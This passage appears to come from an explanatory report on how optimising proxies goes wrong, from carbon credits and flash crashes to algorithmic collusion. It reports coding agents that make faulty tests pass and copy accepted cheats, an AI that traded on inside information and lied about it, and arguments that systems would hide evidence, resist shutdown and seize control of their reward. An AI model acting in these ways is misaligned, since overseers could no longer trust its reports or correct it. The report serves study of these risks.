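Without the caps, the outcome would probably have been worse. Russian plants earned credits through a separate Kyoto scheme with much less international oversight. At one plant, waste sulphur hexafluoride, another powerful greenhouse gas, rose from 2 percent of useful output to 16.9 percent once the plant could earn credits for destroying it, according to Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases*. Schneider estimated that the Russian plants received 28 to 33 million more credits than they should have.

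### Why a regulator might keep paying

A regulator may keep rewarding a plant even after noticing the gaming. *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Calel, 2011), a comment on Schneider's article, explains this with a simple game-theory model of a plant's owner and the CDM's board.

Suppose the plant would emit 100 units of gas without an incinerator and 10 with one. If the owner invested in another business instead of the plant, emissions would be 5. The plant is worth running only if it earns credits.

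1. The board wants the owner to choose the other business, so it announces that the plant will get no credits.
2. The owner runs the plant anyway.
3. The board now has to choose between paying for an incinerator, which leaves 10 units, and refusing, which leaves 100. It pays.
4. The owner expected this from the start, so the threat never had any force.

The board ends up paying for a "reduction" of 90 units at a plant that raised emissions from 5 to 10. Repeating the game doesn't help, because the owner does best by running the plant every time. Calel proposes that the board bind itself in advance, or that governments pay for incinerators directly, without credits.

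In the real case, the correction took years. Plants received their first HFC-23 credits in 2006. The board suspended the method for calculating them in 2010, as CDM Watch (2011) recounts, and later cut the cap on the waste ratio to 1 percent. But critics complained in PR Newswire's *Massive climate subsidies to super greenhouse gas industry to continue* that the new cap did not apply to crediting periods that had already begun.

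The European Union, the main buyer, went further. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 550/2011* (2011) barred companies in the EU's carbon market from using HFC-23 credits from 2013, partly because the huge returns encouraged plants to make as much HCFC-22 as the rules would credit. This was the kind of binding commitment that Calel's board couldn't make, but without credits, plants had little reason to keep running their incinerators. Munnings and colleagues warned that the plants might release gas equivalent to 112 million tonnes of CO2 a year.

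### A gap between the reports and the air

Since 2020, the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, has required countries to destroy HFC-23 as far as possible. Air samples show that most of it has not gone, although reports from governments suggest that it has.

The United Nations' environment agency (UNEP, 2026) reports that known sources and reported destruction imply HFC-23 emissions of 1.6 to 3.7 thousand tonnes a year, but atmospheric measurements put the 2023 total at about 14.2 thousand tonnes. Even after allowing for HFC-23 that forms in the air from other industrial gases, 9.6 to 13.3 thousand tonnes remain unexplained. That is equivalent to 140 to 200 million tonnes of CO2 in one year, about as much as the extra emissions over eight years in Munnings and colleagues' worst case for the credits.

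Broken incinerators or unknown sources could explain the gap, so it doesn't prove that anyone lied. But UNEP notes that the gap widened between 2015 and 2018, when a few developing countries reported destroying more of the gas. *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment* also found that emissions from eastern China, where most of the world's HCFC-22 is made, were well above the reported figures.

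An AI system that a government rewarded for lower reported emissions would have scored very well on HFC-23. Scientists could discover that the reports were wrong because they could independently measure HFC-23 in the air. Air sampling works for a gas with few sources, but most social statistics have no comparable check.

### Russell's ocean

An objective that refers to the air or the sea itself is harder to meet by manipulating reported figures, but it can still go wrong. In a thought experiment by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, people ask a very capable AI system to reverse the acidification of the oceans, which happens because CO2 dissolves in seawater. Nobody thinks to mention oxygen in the request. The system finds a fast chemical reaction that restores the oceans but uses up so much of the atmosphere's oxygen that people suffocate.

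The chemistry is far-fetched. Oxygen has to react with something, and burning all the known reserves of coal, oil and gas would use up well under 1 percent of the oxygen in the air. Spreading crushed alkaline rock in the sea would make it less acidic and need hardly any oxygen. But Russell's argument doesn't depend on this reaction. He argues more generally in *If We Succeed* (2022) that giving a machine a fixed objective will become untenable in real-world uses, because objectives are so hard to specify completely and correctly.

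An AI system clever enough to invent such a reaction would surely know that people need to breathe, but knowing what people want is different from pursuing it. The managers of the HCFC-22 plants presumably knew that the credits were meant to limit warming, yet two of the plants produced less waste only when the waste earned them nothing. Similarly, an AI system whose only goal was to reduce ocean acidity could use its knowledge of breathing to predict how people would react to its plan, and still have no reason to choose a different one.

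The objection is stronger for today's language models. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, imagined a household robot of the late 2020s that is asked for a high-protein dinner, finds no meat in the house and cooks the cat. The robot doesn't understand that the cat matters more to its owner as a pet than as food. A current language model does understand this. If asked to fix the oceans, it would probably discuss side effects, because its developers trained it on human writing and then on people's ratings of its answers. It therefore pursues some of what people mean as well as what they literally say, so Russell's example describes these models badly.

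That protection is weaker when someone gives the model a number to maximise. Mi and colleagues asked a language model to raise GDP in a simulated economy, and it did so by getting people to work longer, although it could no doubt have listed the shortcomings of GDP if asked. Coding agents that change the tests they are supposed to pass could probably also explain what tests are for. An agent that learns from scratch, using only a numerical reward, hasn't learned from text even that people need to breathe.

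Russell proposes building machines that are uncertain about what people want. Such a machine would have a reason to ask before affecting the oxygen supply, even if it estimated that people probably wouldn't mind, because asking takes little effort and could prevent a catastrophe.

### Cooling the planet without removing the cause

An AI system ordered to stop the temperature rising could do it with known chemistry. Large volcanic eruptions cool the Earth for a year or two because they leave sulphate particles in the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather, where the particles reflect sunlight. Aircraft could imitate this by releasing sulphur there, a form of solar geoengineering called stratospheric aerosol injection. The system could meet its target this way while emissions continued, but CO2 would keep building up, and the oceans would keep absorbing it and becoming more acidic.

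The particles fall out within a year or two, so the cooling lasts only as long as the injections do. Suppose emissions would otherwise warm the planet by 0.25°C per decade, and the system holds the temperature steady for 60 years. By then the injections are masking 1.5°C of warming, although the measured temperature is the same as in the first year. If the injections suddenly stop and two-thirds of the masked warming arrives within ten years, the planet warms by 1°C in a decade, four times as fast as it would have without the injections.

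Researchers call this termination shock. In 2007, the climate scientists Damon Matthews and Ken Caldeira simulated a sudden end to geoengineering in a world where emissions had kept growing, and found that warming could be up to 20 times as fast as it was then. Fast warming does more damage than slow warming to the same temperature, because farmers have less time to change crops and forests can't move fast enough.

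Termination shock also undermines the usual remedy for a badly designed AI system, which is to switch it off. Stopping CoastRunners' boat does no harm, and turning off Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot leaves the world as it is. Once a geoengineering system has hidden enough warming, however, switching it off abruptly is dangerous. People could still reduce the injections slowly over several decades, ideally while removing CO2 from the air, but they would have to keep the system running in the meantime.

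Some of the harm from a sudden stop is reversible. The particles take months to fall out, so another country with suitable aircraft could resume the injections before most of the warming arrived. Even a late restart would cool the planet again, but it would not bring back extinct species or undo a famine. The worst outcomes therefore require that the injections were hiding a great deal of warming and that nobody can restart them for years.

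### What climate-policy agents have learned

Nobody has put an AI system in charge of the climate, but researchers have simulated doing so. The rewards they chose show which concerns a designer is likely to leave out.

Research on controlling aerosol injection is mostly at an early stage. *On the Application of Optimal Control Theory to Climate Engineering* (2017) notes that the aims of geoengineering are usually stated only in words, and turns them into a precise optimisation problem. To make the problem solvable by hand, the study uses a climate model with a single temperature for the whole Earth and no rainfall or ocean chemistry for an optimiser to damage. *Stratospheric Aerosol Injection as a Deep Reinforcement Learning Problem* (2019) proposes training an agent on a fast imitation of a full climate model.

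*Advocating Feedback Control for Human-Earth System Applications* (2024) describes a controller that adjusts the injections as new temperature readings come in. It represents temperature at each latitude by three patterns, which roughly capture the global average, the difference between the northern and southern hemispheres, and the difference between the equator and the poles. This improves on using a single average, because a controller can't meet all three targets by overcooling one hemisphere and overheating the other. But none of the three measures ocean acidity, and all of them could be on target even if rainfall shifted to other regions.

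Other researchers have used learning agents to study negotiations between countries. Climate economists traditionally use models that calculate the best policy for each region directly. In RICE-N, a more recent simulator, regions instead learn their policies through reinforcement learning. Rawat reports that, in the set-ups tested, a club of regions that charge tariffs on outsiders' goods can sustain itself, and that different negotiating rules lead to quite different climates from the same starting economy. However, the learned result is not proven to be optimal and can change with the random numbers used in training.

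Realistic climate models are usually too slow for this kind of training. *Climate Surrogates for Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore trained a neural network to imitate one, using 20,000 possible future emissions paths. The imitation runs about 1,000 times faster, with a typical error of less than 0.0004°C. Agents might still exploit its mistakes, so the study suggests running their final emissions through the original model. This check would not catch errors in the original model.

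*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Global Climate Policy Cooperation* (Moll-Elsborg, Lassen and Pereira, 2026) added negotiations to that simulator. Every year from 2016 to 2085, four identical countries propose agreements, accept or reject them, and then decide how much to spend on cutting emissions and on protecting themselves from damage. Each country's reward is minus the sum of its climate damage and its policy costs, so a less negative number is better. The table shows the range over three training runs with medium damage.

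| Penalty for breaking an agreement | Joint reward, without penalties | Peak warming since 1900 | Broken commitments | Highest average commitment (scale 0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −89.5 to −88.2 | 1.54 to 1.56°C | – | – |
| Low | −85.9 to −85.1 | 1.47 to 1.48°C | 5 to 15 of 69 | 0.68 |
| Medium | −85.6 to −85.3 | 1.47°C | 0 | 0.83 |
| High | −88.5 to −85.7 | 1.47 to 1.48°C | 0 | 0.32 |

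Without penalties, some countries left most of the effort to others. A rule that made every country do the same amount scored −87.1, better than the learned policies. Under that rule, any one country could gain by doing less, but the others together would lose more than it gained. Low and medium penalties mostly solved this.

High penalties also produced perfect compliance, but less usefully, because the countries avoided ambitious promises. In at least one run, a country accepted no agreements, so it could not break any. A treaty organisation that judged its success by the share of promises kept would give the medium and high penalties the same perfect score. The damage was limited, though, because peak warming was almost the same under every penalty. Moll-Elsborg and colleagues present the experiment as a proof of concept, not a prediction about real countries.

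Their reward also shows how a temperature objective could go wrong if more actions were available. Damage rises with the fourth power of warming, so cooling the planet from 1.5 to 1.2°C would cut the damage score by 59 percent, even if no CO2 left the air. The simulated countries can't reflect sunlight. If someone added that option and made it cheap, using it would raise the countries' reward, because ocean acidity doesn't lower it. The reward also includes a 15-year forecast of damage at the end but nothing beyond it, so a termination shock after 2100 wouldn't lower it either.

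A designer can include more concerns by setting several limits instead of maximising one score. In 2019, Felix Strnad and colleagues trained agents in two simple "World-Earth" models, which link the economy to the climate. The agents had to stay within environmental limits while keeping living standards above a minimum. In the strategies they learned, the timing of carbon taxes and subsidies for renewable energy was crucial. Limits reduce the incentive to push any one number to an extreme, but they protect only what the designers thought to limit.

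### How far each route could go

Gaming emissions reports or carbon credits is very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe by itself. The worst estimate for the HFC-23 credits, 147 million tonnes over eight years, is about 0.3 percent of one year's global emissions. If every climate measure were wrong in the same direction for decades, governments might plan for far less warming than they got. Even then, the error would become clear as temperatures rose. Ord's estimate of a one in 1,000 chance of existential catastrophe already covers climate change in general.

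Using up the oxygen would be existential by itself, but only if a suitable reaction exists and the system could run it on a planetary scale before anyone stopped it. Nobody has identified such a reaction, so the example helps explain how an omission could be fatal but provides little evidence that a fatal omission is likely.

Cutting CO2 too quickly could cause a catastrophe if it disrupted food or energy supplies. But people notice hunger and blackouts within weeks, and a government can reopen a power station. The damage would be permanent only if something prevented people from reversing the cuts, or if the shortages set off a larger conflict.

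Termination shock is the most physically plausible of these routes to lasting damage, but it also requires a second failure that stops the injections and keeps any capable country from restarting them. A nuclear war or a severe pandemic might do both, and the rapid warming would then damage the harvests of a society already struggling to feed itself.

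## How one failure spreads through markets and shared AI models

A termination shock reaches full severity only if a second disaster keeps people from restarting the injections. In finance, the first failure often causes the second. Automated systems can trade faster than people can react. Banks and funds also lend to each other and own the same assets, so one firm's forced sale lowers the value of what the others hold. And firms that rely on the same model, data or objective can all make the same mistake at once, even if they never deal with each other.

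### The flash crash of May 6, 2010

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered in less than half an hour. The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large companies. The table follows *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), the official account by the American market regulators, the CFTC and SEC. In it, high-frequency traders are firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second and rarely hold anything for long.

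| Time (New York) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | On a day of falling prices, a fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:32 to 2:41 | High-frequency traders and others buy; the high-frequency traders build up about 3,300 contracts |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders sell about 2,000 contracts to reduce their holdings, and the price falls about 3 percent |
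| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | They trade over 27,000 contracts, largely with each other, but add only about 200 to their holdings; the price falls another 1.7 percent |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's software halts E-mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then recovers |
| 2:45 to 3:00 | Buyers disappear from the markets for many individual shares, and some shares trade at a penny, others at $100,000 |

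Too few buyers wanted to keep the contracts. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, investors who wanted to reduce their holdings sold about 80,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45, while those who wanted to increase them bought about 50,000. That left about 30,000 for others to hold, and high-frequency traders would keep only about a tenth of those. Firms that trade on price differences between markets spread the fall to the stock market by buying the cheap futures and selling shares or SPY, a fund that owns the shares in the index. The E-mini fell 5 percent and SPY fell 6 percent in four and a half minutes.

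The fund company's program also had a badly chosen target. Each minute, it aimed to sell contracts equal to 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High volume usually means that a market can absorb a large sale, but that afternoon much of the volume came from high-frequency traders passing the same contracts back and forth. If this trading raised volume from 10,000 contracts a minute to 30,000, the program would triple its sales from 900 to 2,700, even though no new buyers had arrived. An earlier sale of the same size had taken the company more than five hours, and this one took 20 minutes. The program was far simpler than any modern AI system, but its failure is an example of extremal Goodhart.

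There is still dispute over how much of the crash this one program explains. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by trading ahead of slower participants. The published version of the study adds that their trading pattern did not change as prices fell, so they apparently made the crash worse by trading as they did every day. WatersTechnology's *(Still) Deconstructing the Flash Crash* (2016) still listed the fund company, high-frequency trading, typing errors and a trader in London as possible causes, alone or in combination.

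The five-second halt is the best-supported part of the story. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, said that the pause let traders enter, change or cancel orders, and that the buying that followed turned the market around. Five seconds is too short for people to reconsider their trades, so the halt probably worked by interrupting a chain of automatic orders. The market stayed fragile afterwards. FIA, a futures trade body, reported that the gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal, but far fewer orders were waiting to trade than before.

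In the stock market, the exchanges simply cancelled more than 20,000 trades whose prices were at least 60 percent away from those of a few minutes earlier.

### Meeting the rules without being safe

Banks pursue profit under rules meant to keep them from ruining themselves and everyone else. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a set of lectures on financial stability, Danielsson (2026) argues that these rules are an unusually good target for an AI system to optimise against because they are public and change slowly, and that the most damaging strategies would be legal. An AI system could find ways to borrow that the rules don't count as borrowing, or get a portfolio through a stress test without reducing its real risk.

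A hypothetical bank has 5 of its own money and 100 of assets, and the rules cap its assets at 20 times its own money. If the assets lose 4 percent, the bank loses 4 and survives. An AI system then finds a contract that lets the bank stop reporting 30 of its assets while keeping their risk. Its reported assets fall to 70, so the bank buys 30 more. It reports 100 again but is exposed to losses on 130, so a 4 percent fall would cost it 5.2, more than the 5 it has of its own.

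Human bankers did much the same before 2008, when they moved loans into separate companies that the rules largely ignored. AI would search for such loopholes faster and more thoroughly, in many banks at once. Danielsson also points out that fines and prison don't deter an AI system, so the supervisor has to control the bank and the bank has to control its AI. He cites a controlled study in which an AI told to maximise profits and obey securities law traded on inside information and then lied about it. This is a problem for supervisors, although the bank's managers, who decide what the system may do, can still go to prison.

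Supervisors might miss the hidden risk even if they used AI themselves. Danielsson expects most of them to use the same few models as the banks, because they can't afford to build better ones. A risk that the model fails to detect would then be missing from both the bank's report and the supervisor's check, and their agreement would look like confirmation.

This is still mostly argument. An earlier paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (Danielsson, Macrae and Uthemann, 2019), listed optimisation against the system among the ways AI could destabilise finance, but neither it nor the lectures identify a crisis that AI caused. In November 2024, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the regulators of the major economies, warned about reliance on a few AI suppliers and about markets moving together. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee raised a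 possibility closer to reward hacking: trading models might learn that they profit from market stress, and then act to make it more likely.

### Sell or hold

Danielsson estimates that banks try to make money on perhaps 999 days out of 1,000. On the remaining day, when a crisis threatens, they try to survive, and each bank has to decide whether to sell assets and withdraw its loans or keep both.

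Suppose selling now costs a bank 2, while holding costs 20 if a crisis follows and nothing if it doesn't. The bank should sell if it thinks the chance of a crisis is above 2/20, or 10 percent. But that chance depends on what the other banks do. If everyone expects the others to hold, the chance might be 5 percent, so they all hold and the danger passes. If everyone expects the others to sell, the chance is close to 100 percent, so they all sell and cause the crisis they feared.

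AI could therefore calm a market or destabilize it. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) say the result depends on the severity of the shock, the systems' objectives and how the systems respond to each other. A system that decided to hold might even buy from panicking humans. But if it decided to sell, it would sell at once, because the first sellers get the best prices. When the investment firm Archegos collapsed in 2021, Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank sold early and lost little, while Credit Suisse and Nomura were slow and lost $5.5 billion and $2.87 billion respectively. Danielsson expects AI to shorten crises from days or weeks to minutes or hours.

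Speed also weakens the usual remedy, emergency lending by a central bank. In the example, a loan that reduced the loss from holding on from 20 to 5 would raise the threshold for selling from 10 to 40 percent, so fewer scares would become crises. But if officials need two days to arrange the loan and the selling takes an hour, the threshold stays at 10 percent. A central bank could make the lending automatic, but the trigger would become one more published rule to optimise against.

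### Ten banks, one model

Suppose that each of ten banks has a 5 percent chance of misjudging a particular shock so badly that it fails. The average number of failures is 0.5 whether or not the banks' errors are related, but the chance that all ten fail depends on how closely they are related. In the middle row of the table, there is a 0.5 percent chance of a flaw that affects all ten banks, and the rest of each bank's risk is independent.

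| Source of the errors | At least one bank fails | At least five fail | All ten fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 40% | 1 in 16,000 | 1 in 10 trillion |
| Mostly independent, with a small shared flaw | 37% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| One shared model | 5% | 5% | 5% |

If errors are independent, the probability that all ten fail together is 0.05¹⁰, or about 1 in 10 trillion. With one shared model, it is 5 percent. Even the small shared flaw makes total failure about 50 billion times as likely as independent errors do, but it hardly changes the first column, so a regulator who counted individual failures would see almost no difference.

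Monoculture, the reliance of many institutions on one model, can look like an improvement. In the last row, 95 out of 100 shocks cause no failures, compared with 60 in the first. If the shared model also had an error rate of 1 percent instead of 5, every bank would have a good reason to adopt it. The chance of losing all ten banks would still be far higher than with ten worse models.

The first row makes human bankers look safer than they are, however, because their errors aren't independent either. In August 2007, forced sales by one or more large quantitative funds caused losses at many other funds that had no formal connection to them but held similar shares. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) describes this as the human precedent for crowding among AI traders. In the paper's simulation of two trading agents, crowding raised the risk of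 a joint loss from 39.2 to 79.3 percent. The data are synthetic, so the figures illustrate the mechanism but don't estimate the size of the effect in a real market. The practical importance of monoculture depends on how much more alike banks' decisions become when they use the same AI model, which nobody seems to have measured.

Banks that share one model could still act largely independently if they use it for different jobs, with different data and human approval. Trading systems built on different models can also end up acting alike. If one sells and the price falls, others may treat the fall as news and sell too. Danielsson suggests that systems that keep learning could train each other this way, through prices alone.

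### High prices that nobody agreed on

Pricing algorithms can also reach a harmful result together without any of them making an error. In the standard experiment, published in 2020 by the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues, two simulated firms sell similar products and set their prices at the same time, round after round. Each firm uses Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning that keeps a running estimate of the profit each price will bring, given the prices in the previous round. The algorithms start with no knowledge of the market, can't send messages and aren't told to cooperate.

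Calvano and colleagues measured the result by the share of the possible gain from collusion that the firms achieved:

Δ = (profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

On a profit scale where 0 is full competition and 1 is perfect collusion, the algorithms typically reached 0.7 to 0.9. If a firm would earn 100 under full competition and 150 under perfect collusion, it would earn 135 to 145 at those scores, at its customers' expense.

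To find out what kept prices high, the researchers forced one algorithm to undercut the other for a single round. The rival cut its price in response, which made undercutting unprofitable, and both then gradually returned to the high price. Human cartels discipline their members in the same way. The effect weakened with more firms but did not disappear.

One objection was that the algorithms needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this. At one price an hour, 500,000 rounds would take 57 years, though a firm could train the algorithms in a simulator first. The objection weakened in 2024, when Sara Fish and colleagues put agents based on GPT-4, a language model, into a similar market for 300 rounds. The agents saw past prices, sales and profits, and could write notes to themselves. They were told to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion. They soon charged more than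 firms would if they were competing. When the instructions included a reminder that a lower price usually sells more, prices were lower but still above the competitive level. The agents wrote in their notes about avoiding price wars, and the researchers found that this concern contributed to the high prices.

Each firm asked for profit and got it, so by the firms' own standard this is not reward hacking. The true objective that suffers is society's. Society allows firms to seek profit because it expects competition to keep prices down. Testing one agent at a time would not reveal the problem, because the high price depends on how the two agents respond to each other.

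Similar behaviour appears in simulated financial markets. Aldridge and Krawciw summarise work by Winston Dou and colleagues in which trading agents trained by reinforcement learning earned collusive profits without any agreement. Prices then carried less information, and trading became harder. In a related study of bubbles, agents sometimes failed to coordinate, which steadied prices, and sometimes learned to ride the bubble together. Such collusion makes people poorer and may make markets more fragile, but high prices alone fall far short of a catastrophe.

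### Coding agents that copy an accepted cheat

AI agents can also pick up reward hacks from each other. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with coding agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so correct code would fail it. The agents had instructions not to write code to fit particular tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent that made the faulty test pass had therefore cheated.

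Agents based on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7 percent of the time when they worked alone. Vaid then put them in teams with a shared record of everyone's code from the previous round. An automatic check labelled code in the record as accepted if it passed the visible tests. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33 percent cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence that told agents how code came to be accepted. In later rounds, 94 percent of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work.

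That comparison probably exaggerates the effect of seeing a cheat. The records came from live teammates working on the same problem, and a problem that tempts one agent is likely to tempt the next. In a more controlled experiment, Vaid decided how many accepted cheats each agent saw:

| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
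| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The effect is still very large, but it isn't universal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. That result may depend on the set-up, too. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) found, according to Vaid, that an earlier Claude model copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did. In that study, small models that had learned to cheat in training passed the habit to stronger models through code and shared memory.

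Cheats still influenced other agents after they were caught. When the record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96 percent to 68 percent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. Vaid offers two explanations, which may both be right. One is that agents treat the label as permission. The other is that the code shows them how to get past a test that no honest solution can pass.

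Honest agents could limit cheating by speaking up early. When an agent posted a warning in the team chat before the cheat had a label, 20 percent of the others cheated, compared with 82 percent when the cheat was already recorded as accepted.

Vaid also placed one cheating agent in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the code of six neighbours. The share of cheaters rose from 11 percent in the first round after the cheat to 30 percent three rounds later, but only to 12 percent when honest agents posted warnings. When the agents then received a second problem, all 3,055 followed the rule. Cheating carried over more within a single conversation. Agents that went straight on to another problem, with a blank record, cheated 70 percent of the time if they had seen an accepted cheat during the first problem and 32 percent of the time if they hadn't. When a fresh agent took over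 with only the first agent's notes, the gap narrowed to 39 percent against 32.

All the tasks were programming problems with a broken test, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often agents would cheat at other work. But the result undermines the common safety check of testing an agent alone. If a government found that a single agent followed the rules and then deployed thousands of copies with a shared record, it would not have tested how the agents behave when they share that record.

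### What has contained financial crises

After the flash crash, exchanges introduced trading pauses for individual shares, which Schapiro (2010), then head of the SEC, presented to Congress as protection against a repeat. Kiplinger's *Lessons from the May 6 Flash Crash* describes the trigger as a price move of 10 percent within five minutes. Pauses work well when the problem is speed, but they do less when sellers have a lasting reason to sell, and they can backfire if traders rush to get out before trading stops. China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016 and abandoned it within a week because it seemed to be adding to the panic. A pause also wouldn't change the underlying model if ten banks shared one, so they would still be using it when trading resumed.

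Capital gives a bank time that a pause doesn't, because a bank with more capital can survive larger errors, including errors it shares with every other bank. After the 2008 crisis, international rules raised the core capital that banks should hold from 2 percent of their risk-weighted assets to 7 percent, including a buffer they can draw on in bad times. However, the requirement depends on the bank's reported assets, so the made-up bank above could meet it and still be in danger.

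If both protections fail, governments can step in. In the United States alone, Congress authorized $700 billion for a rescue in 2008, and central banks lent far more. A central bank can create as much of its own currency as it needs during a panic, which makes a financial collapse easier to stop than most other disasters.

History is the strongest evidence against treating a market crash as an existential risk. American output fell by more than a quarter between 1929 and 1933, and about a quarter of workers were unemployed. But the farms and factories remained, and output eventually passed its old peak. The Depression did its worst damage through politics, by helping the Nazis gain power in Germany. Even the war that followed, which killed tens of millions of people, did not end civilisation.

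These protections work partly because much of finance consists of claims and promises, which people can cancel, postpone or guarantee. Food, electricity and clean water are different. If the companies that run a continent's power grids all relied on one flawed model, the arithmetic would be the same as for the ten banks, but nobody could cancel a blackout as the exchanges cancelled the penny trades. Engineers would have to restart the power stations, and how quickly they could do so would depend on how much equipment had survived and whether they could run the grid without the model.

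## From gaming a score to resisting correction

Engineers can run a power grid without its AI model only if the model does nothing to stop them. When the exchanges cancelled the penny trades in 2010, no trading program tried to prevent it. Many researchers expect a more capable system to be more likely to resist such corrections, because its score would usually fall if people switched it off or changed its objective. It would then have a reason to seek power (resources, influence or protection from shutdown), which helps with almost any objective. If it succeeded, a repairable failure might become permanent, because the system would work against every later attempt to fix it. People could also lose control gradually without any system resisting them, but many arguments that AI could cause an existential catastrophe depend on resistance.

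### Why almost any objective could favour staying on

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Stephen Omohundro argued that even a chess-playing robot would be dangerous without special precautions. Even without being hostile, it would resist being shut down, because it can't win games while switched off. It would also break into other machines to copy itself and take resources without regard for anyone's safety. Bostrom generalized the argument in 2012 as "instrumental convergence". Some means make success more likely for a wide range of goals, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He listed self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources.

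Suppose an AI system has the objective of minimising a country's reported emissions over the next 30 years, and has found that it can leave some sources out of the reports. The argument then goes as follows:

1. The system compares plans by the total reported emissions that each would lead to.
2. It predicts that officials who discover the missing sources will change its objective or switch it off.
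3. Reported emissions would then go up, so plans that end this way get worse scores.
4. Some other plan makes this less likely, perhaps by hiding the evidence or by making ministries dependent on the system.
5. Nothing in the objective counts against that plan, so the system chooses it.

Reward hacking makes the conflict worse. If the objective matched what officials wanted, they would seldom have a reason to change it. When it doesn't match, correcting the system lowers its score, and the more the system has gained by cheating, the more it would lose.

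The argument depends on every step, and designers can block some of them. The boat in CoastRunners could not have taken the second step, because it had no information about the people who trained it. A designer could also score the system only on this year's reports, so that a shutdown next year would not lower its score. Adding a penalty for interfering with officials is less reliable, because any definition of interference is another proxy.

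Alexander Turner and colleagues gave the idea a mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They measured an agent's power in a state by how well it could do from there, averaged over many possible goals. Leaving out a scaling factor and the reward for the state itself,

Power(s) = average over goals R of V(s, R)

where V(s, R) is the most reward that an agent with goal R could expect to collect starting from state s. An agent with more options has more power, because whatever its goal is, one of those options is more likely to suit it.

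Suppose an agent will end up in one of ten lasting states, one of which is being switched off. If its goal assigns each state a value at random, being off is the best state for only one goal in ten. If the agent could reach 99 other states by staying on, being off would be best for only one goal in 100. Turner and colleagues prove a related result without assuming that goals are random. If the environment has certain symmetries, then for any goal, most of the ways to shuffle its values among the outcomes favour the choice that keeps more outcomes open.

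### An agent that controls its own reward

Instrumental convergence applies to an agent with almost any goal, but it can't be used to predict which goal training by reward would produce. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably try to control the reward itself.

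They imagine a box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how well the world is going. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward. The agent's experience fits two explanations equally well, because the number on the box and the number the camera sees have always been the same. The reward might depend on the box, as the designers intended, or on whatever is in front of the camera. The argument has six premises:

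1. An advanced agent can think of possible explanations for its reward at least as well as people can, so it will consider both.
2. It understands when learning is worth the cost, and acts accordingly.
3. It has no strong built-in preference for the explanation that the designers had in mind.
4. Finding out which explanation is right costs little. The agent could hold a card with "1" on it in front of the camera and see what reward it gets.
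5. If no theoretical argument rules something out, an agent with enough possible actions can probably do it. There is therefore probably some way for the agent to take lasting control of the camera.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat weaker opponents at any game it can win. People who want their camera back are such opponents.

The card earns the full reward, so the agent learns that its reward depends only on what the camera records. Someone could still take the card away, which gives the agent a reason to guard against people. Suppose it expects to earn one point per step for a million steps. Reducing the chance of losing the camera at the start by 0.1 percentage points raises its expected total by 1,000 points. However safe the camera already is, more protection would still add to that total, so the agent keeps using energy and materials on it and eventually takes what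 people need to live.

An agent rewarded for low official inflation could face the same choice between controlling prices and changing the published figure. Faking the figure would be ordinary reward hacking. Cohen and colleagues argue that the agent would also have a reason to stop anyone from correcting it. They also discuss designs that would avoid the problem, including agents that imitate people and agents that plan only for a short session in a sealed room.

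### Does a trained agent want reward?

Turner himself disputed the idea that a trained agent would care about its reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he pointed out that the training procedure uses reward to change the agent, by strengthening whatever computation came before it. If a robot gets a reward each time it puts rubbish in a bin, training makes it more likely to do so again, and the robot may come to care about tidy floors, bins or something we have no word for. If it never covered the camera during training, training never strengthened a habit of covering it. A robot that understood its own training might even avoid easy reward, much as a person may refuse an addictive drug to avoid becoming addicted.

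Cohen and colleagues' agent is designed to maximise predicted reward, so the objection doesn't refute their argument about that agent. But it does cast doubt on whether ordinary training would produce such an agent. The third premise is also weaker for language models, because they learn from human writing what people usually mean by a request.

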